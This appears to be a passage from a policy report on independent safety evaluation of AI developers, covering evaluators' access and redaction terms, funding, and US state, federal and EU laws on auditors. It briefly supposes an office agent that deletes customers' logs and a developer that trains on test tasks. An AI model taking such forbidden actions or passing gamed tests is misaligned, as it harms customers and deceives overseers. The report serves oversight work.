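| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Close to that of an employee | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR can dispute redactions publicly without revealing the contents |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact | Evaluators can dispute redactions publicly |
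| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | Depends on that approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact; OpenAI received all 61 pages | None |

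The pilot's last term was the worst for readers because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo's terms are a clear improvement.

OpenAI's other three agreements differ from Apollo's. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's conduct tests, can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some of what it learns, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience". That makes Goodfire's work closer to consulting than to the reporting an administering body would do.

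Goodfire also illustrates a conflict of interest that rules about fees would not cover. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a strong reason to keep the developer happy. An administering body should therefore disclose any talks about a sale or merger, as it would disclose its shareholders.

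### Who can talk to the staff?

Access to employees can matter as much as access to the model, because employees know which tests the company skipped and which warnings it ignored. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report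 the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

The attestation rule is sensible because an engineer speaking casually may be wrong or out of date, and a false statement in a published report is difficult to take back. The requirement to involve OpenAI before a conversation is much harder to defend. Suppose an engineer working on the office agent knows that the developer trained it on 40 of the 300 test tasks. The engineer is unlikely to volunteer this if the employer will know about the conversation beforehand. An administering body could keep the attestation rule for publication and still insist on private interviews, as METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement.

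Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. A developer has good reason to reject someone with a history of leaking, but it could also reject the most sceptical person on the team without anyone outside knowing. The body should publish how many people a developer rejected and the general grounds, such as security or a tie to a rival.

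### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations fall far short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Thezvi adds that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

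Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni said that colleagues had no good answer when asked why the talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment.

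OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

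The dismissed researchers may have a grievance, but their main point doesn't depend on trusting them. A person who can't read the company's messages and needs permission to talk to most colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, since Anthropic had announced closer access for METR a month earlier. OpenAI's terms look better when compared with the rest of Anthropic's programme. Apollo has more freedom to publish than SecureBio, and its right to explain the effect of redactions is similar to what Anthropic offers its middle tier.

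Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. If Anthropic and METR had a serious disagreement, no regulator would insist that METR stay.

### What redaction costs the reader

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry one company's secrets to another, deliberately or not, and some findings would help attackers. METR tries to reduce the first risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR's team inside Anthropic is kept separate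 even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

That separation protects Anthropic, but it also prevents the team's colleagues outside the company from checking the team's findings against the evidence. The body could solve this by giving one or two reviewers who don't work in the developer's offices clearance to see everything.

A METR report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks, in work separate from the embedded programme. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

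Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR is worried about. The safety reason supports the same decision as the commercial one, and outsiders can't easily judge it without seeing the details.

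But the redactions didn't amount to a veto. METR also reported that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published that criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want it kept quiet.

Readers can make allowances for a missing finding only if they know something was removed. Suppose ten developers publish reports on independently administered tests, and two of the developers have removed their worst finding. If the reports show where cuts were made, readers can be wary of just those two; otherwise they have to be wary of all ten, including the eight that hid nothing. Honest developers would therefore benefit from a rule requiring every redaction to be marked.

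The rule should cover small redactions as well as important ones. In its early 2026 assessment of four companies, METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR may have judged correctly each time, but readers don't have to rely on such judgements when a body marks every cut.

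A test like the office one needs far less secrecy than a study of how a company trains its models. The contract could let the developer redact the exact wording of hidden instructions, customers' data and anything that would help an attacker. It could list facts that nobody may redact, including the version tested, the number of runs, the score, a plain description of each forbidden action, and any access the developer refused. Each redaction would be labeled with its category, and the evaluators would add a sentence on whether it affects the conclusion. Disputes about redactions would go to the outside arbitrator.

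### Donations, pools, levies and random assignment

Donations let an evaluator work without charging the companies it tests. METR's donors, for example, committed about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* of August 2026. But donations are less suitable for a routine service that has to continue year after year, because donors can lose interest and have their own views about AI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does use a significant amount of free computing from them. An administering body could avoid that smaller dependence by paying the normal price for any model it runs.

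Other arrangements solve different parts of the problem:

| Arrangement | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An evaluator's pay doesn't depend on pleasing one developer | Contributors can leave the pool or try to control it |
| Compulsory levy | A developer can't stop paying after a bad result | The developer may still choose the evaluators |
| Random assignment | A developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator | It needs several competent teams without conflicts |
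| Repeat checks | Careless or lenient scoring is more likely to come to light | Two teams with the same training may miss the same things |

Some invented figures for the office test show why the details of a pool matter. If four people spend an average of 12 days each on a test, at $1,500 per person per day, their time costs $72,000. Computing, equipment and outside experts might bring the total to $100,000. At that rate, a team that completes 15 tests a year costs $1.5 million, or $500,000 for each of three developers that need five tests each.

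If the developer pays $100,000 per test, it saves money every time it decides that a change to the agent is too small to report. A fixed contribution of $500,000 a year removes that incentive, because an extra test costs the developer nothing. But it gives the body a reason to run fewer or cheaper tests, so the body should publish how many tests it was required to run and how many it completed.

A voluntary pool with few contributors still leaves the body dependent on each of them. If three developers contribute equally and one leaves after a failed test, the body loses a third of its income, just as it would if that developer had been paying it directly. With 20 equal contributors, it would lose 5%. There aren't 20 leading AI developers, but insurers and large customers could contribute too, since they use the results. Contributors could also pay three years in advance, with no right to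 a refund. A compulsory levy would make the body's income more secure, but only a government can impose one.

The pool's administrators need as much scrutiny as its contributors. If developers held most of the seats on its board, they could jointly choose a lenient evaluator instead of each choosing their own. Contributors could sit on the board as long as they had no say over which team tests which developer, what a team earns or what it reports.

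Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Requiring them only to rotate evaluators would be weaker. Under Gujarat's old system, factories had to change auditors after three years but could choose the replacement, so auditors still benefited from being known as lenient.

Choosing an evaluator at random is harder because there are so few AI evaluators. If there are three teams and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to draw from. A newly assigned team also has to learn the developer's systems, and the developer has to trust another group with its secrets. As a compromise, the body could draw one team for all five of a year's tests and then draw again. If only one team is eligible, the body could still draw the two graders at random from a larger group.

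None of this would help if a developer could offer generous access to one team and very little to another, as OpenAI's separate agreements allow. Each developer should therefore sign the terms on access, interviews and redaction before the draw, when it doesn't know which team they will apply to.

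## Do any laws already provide for such a body?

No known law creates a body to approve a developer's protocol, run it and report the outcome, but several laws and proposals cover parts of this work. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and two federal proposals would have government-licensed assessors examine the most capable models twice a year.

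Most of these schemes haven't started. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and California has until 1 January of that year to write its criteria, so nobody can yet say how well either works.

| Instrument | Status | Who approves the assessor | Who must undergo assessment, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Nobody; the developer hires an auditor | Large developers, yearly from 2028 |
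| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody, under this law itself |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody; it sets up a voluntary pilot |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | Developers of the most capable models, twice a year |
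| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Very large developers, twice a year |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code, July 2025 | Nobody; the developer appoints evaluators who meet the code's conditions | Signatories, before releasing a model with "systemic risk", with exceptions |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge, 2026 | Nobody; each company hires its own auditor | Signatories, with no fixed schedule |

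### Where assessment is compulsory

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for the most powerful models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies that requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay an auditor to check every year whether it has complied with the Act.

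The Act sets conditions for auditors but doesn't require a state office to approve them. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Auditors can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which would seriously hinder any attempt to compare hundreds of test records.

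The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice describes one accepted way to do that. A developer that signs it commits to using qualified outside evaluators as well as its own staff. It can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any. After a failed search, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers might use that exception often.

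Few other governments go this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on what they found.

California's SB 813 doesn't require developers to undergo outside assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for such assessments. Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary for companies. The state may approve up to five assessors, and a research institute will evaluate the pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). BABL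 AI, a company that sells AI audits, gave 1 July 2027 as the starting date for an earlier, very similar version of the pilot.

The White House accord has the earliest deadline, the end of 2026. Kalkar and colleagues object that it endorses self-regulation because each company chooses its own auditor.

The compulsory schemes would mostly not cover the office agent. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both federal proposals also concentrate on catastrophic risk. An agent that deletes a customer's logs would matter under these rules only if the deletion were part of a much larger incident. The agent's developer would probably have to volunteer for a scheme like Connecticut's, or pay for a test that no law requires.

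### Whose test would the assessor use?

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would leave the least room for a developer's own protocol. CAISI would set the safety outcomes models must meet. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which welcomes the draft, assessors would have to examine the models with their own tools and methods. An assessor could perhaps also run the developer's test, but couldn't rely on it alone.

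The FRONTIER AI Act also points towards an outside standard, since it calls for CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks. So does Connecticut's pilot, in which the state sets the safety standards, according to a Fathom press release. Those standards may be existing law, since the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the earlier version describes the assessors' task as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

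Illinois comes closest to using the developer's own rules. The developer writes a safety framework, which the Act defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run its hacking test three times before each release and publish every result. If the auditor finds records of five runs but only one published result, the audit report must describe the deviation, which would expose the selective reporting.

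However, the auditor doesn't have to run the hacking test, and the Act guarantees access to "materials", which might not include a working copy of the model. So an Illinois audit is much closer to the compliance reviews described earlier than to independent administration.

A developer could still use the Illinois law to commit itself to independent administration. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the developer wrote there that a named body would run its hacking test before every release, skipping the test would violate the framework, and the state could seek a fine. The developer could later remove the commitment by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

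SB 813 does not settle whether a body that runs other people's protocols could become an IVO. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants are to propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency is to consider whether they are capable of "identifying the metrics and methodologies" behind an assessment. Such a body might not qualify if "identifying" means choosing the metrics and methodologies, but if it means finding out what they are and stating them clearly, the body would do that whenever it reviewed a protocol.

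The agency must also consider whether the IVO has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. A body that relied on the developer's servers to run the office test might fail that condition. The agency could settle both points when it writes its criteria.

The EU code calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't seem to prohibit an outside evaluator from running a test that the developer designed. The White House accord is vague enough to allow almost any method.

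AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, report whether the developer followed its own safety protocols, and list any gaps in their evidence or access. A test of whether an agent deletes logs would not usually be such an audit, so the people who ran it might not need to register.

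If the office developer did need such an audit, it would have to hire someone else. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating a process they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. A body that had administered the office test would probably have operated part of the developer's testing process, so it couldn't later audit that part.

### What happens after a bad result?

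In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. This is close to the rule proposed earlier that every redaction should be visible.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The law also covers larger companies, which would hardly notice the fine, although they might care more about the bad publicity.

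The attorney general can seek a fine when a developer breaks its own framework, but not simply because a model did badly in a test. Releasing a model that fails the hacking test is a violation if the developer promised in its framework to withhold such models, but probably not if it promised only to "consider the results". Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, although even a vague framework would be public.

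Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the assessor would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The attorneys general could then ask a court for penalties or an order against the developer. According to Fathom's comparison, a proposal from Anthropic goes further and would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's proposal would give the government only an advisory role.

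Under a separate draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress, the government would step in only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An assessor could publish a finding of a serious but smaller danger, but it wouldn't trigger government action.

The EU already has stronger powers under the AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can restrict a model, order its recall, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers are set in law, they also apply to developers that never signed the code.

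California and Connecticut rely more on what happens if someone sues the developer. Under California's SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm. Connecticut gives verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a much bigger reward for certification. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Dropping this presumption was probably wise while tests are so unreliable. It would have made a pass very valuable in court, which would have given developers more reason to choose a lenient assessor.

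### Approving assessors is a different job

Kalkar and colleagues propose a designation and oversight body, which would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check their work afterwards. It would first judge them on what it can verify now, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the field and record-keeping. It would also require validated methods once researchers have developed some. A small IVO might need only detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, with no separate compliance department.

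The oversight body would also reread a selection of finished evaluations. It would choose some at random and others because they concerned especially serious decisions or because of a credible complaint. It could accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO that had reached an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the oversight body would pause the IVO's new assignments and might end its designation.

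Kalkar and colleagues say that the oversight body must not carry out evaluations itself. The administering body runs the office test, and the oversight body assesses whether the administering body is fit to do such work and may later read its records. An organisation that did both jobs would be inspecting its own graders.

A buyer can learn little about any one test from oversight by sampling. Suppose the administering body completes 15 tests a year, the oversight body rereads three at random, and one of the 15 contains a serious error. The chance of finding that error is 20%. If three of the 15 are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is about 52%. The oversight body would notice a habit of careless scoring within a year or two, but it could easily miss a single mistake that mattered to a particular hospital.

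The proposal also gives the IVO a different role from an administering body, because the IVO writes the plan for each evaluation, including the question and the methods, before testing begins. The proposal would have to change to let a developer write the protocol, though the oversight body could judge an organisation that administers protocols in much the same way as it would judge an IVO.

### Does state approval keep out sham assessors?

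Suppose the office developer's former sales director sets up the "Agent Safety Institute", hires two friends and starts selling reports that find no safety problems. The name sounds official, and most buyers can't tell whether the institute is competent.

Illinois would deal with such a firm only after the firm had done its work, if at all. The attorney general could then argue that the developer hadn't obtained a genuine independent audit. The audit report would give readers some help, because it must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

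Under California's registry, the institute would have to describe its procedures and give the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. AB 1405 also bars anyone from auditing work they had material responsibility for at the company during the previous 12 months. But the registry mostly publishes what auditors say about themselves. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job at the company during an audit, but doesn't limit where they work afterward. The 2025 version would have stopped them from joining the company for 12 months after an audit.

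Designation under SB 813 should do better, because the agency has to examine an applicant's qualifications and independence in advance. IVOs must also report changes in their funding every year. Under a rule like that, the National Arbitration Forum's alleged ties to debt collectors would have been harder, or at least riskier, to hide, since an IVO could lose its designation for making a false statement.

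State approval can't remove every reason for assessors to be lenient. Gujarat's environmental auditors had state certificates and still passed many factories that exceeded pollution limits. A state that approves AI assessors but lets developers choose and pay them should expect some of the same leniency.

### Who controls the approval?

An official who can approve assessors can also use that power for political ends. CAISI belongs to a department whose head the president appoints, so a new administration could favour assessors that share its views or reject one that had embarrassed a friendly company. Connecticut can approve no more than five assessors, which makes each refusal matter more. California can consider suspending an IVO for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity or competence. That rule is useful against fraudulent assessors, but it is broad enough that officials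 could also use it to threaten an honest assessor over an unpopular finding.

The industry might also capture the process. California must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies will probably notice if a rule favours one of them, but they all benefit from rules that are easy to meet.

Kalkar and colleagues think a body outside government might be better protected from political changes and limits on public salaries. Their example is ABET, a nonprofit that accredits US engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals. But a private body would need protection from its funders, and voters couldn't remove the people who ran it. Whether public or private, the approving body should publish its reasons for each refusal and let the applicant appeal.

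### Can the rules keep up?

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. She argued that a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied, in effect, that registered auditors could build the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors.

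Bennett is right about the lack of standards, but waiting for them would leave the Agent Safety Institute free to do business in the meantime. Some rules don't depend on new science. For example, the state can forbid an auditor from owning shares in the developer it audits without having a validated test of AI deception.

Rules about test methods will go out of date much faster. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months. At that rate, each company will release about 14 models between September 2026, when AB 1405 was signed, and January 2029, when the registry opens. A method written into the law at the start could be useless by then. California avoided some of this risk by requiring the agency to review its IVO criteria regularly and by telling auditors to use recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

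Illinois took a greater risk by writing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into the Act. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, that model falls below the threshold. A company whose models all stayed below it would need no audit, however dangerous they were.

Small assessors may also struggle to afford approval. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the registry. If 20 auditors had to cover the lower figure through fees, each would pay $250,000 a year. That would drive out some of the competent newcomers the field needs.

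### When approval looks like a safety certificate

A buyer who sees that a state-approved organisation tested the office agent may conclude that the state considers the agent safe. To prevent this, the two California laws require the agency's website to say that the agency doesn't endorse any AI system by publishing criteria for IVOs, or recommend auditors by registering them.

Few buyers will read that page. They are more likely to see an advertisement, and AB 1405 requires registered auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for their audits. Buyers can use the number to look the auditor up, but those who don't may mistake it for a seal of approval. The disclaimer would be more useful beside the number and in the test report. The office report could say, "California has designated this organisation but has not examined this agent or the test."
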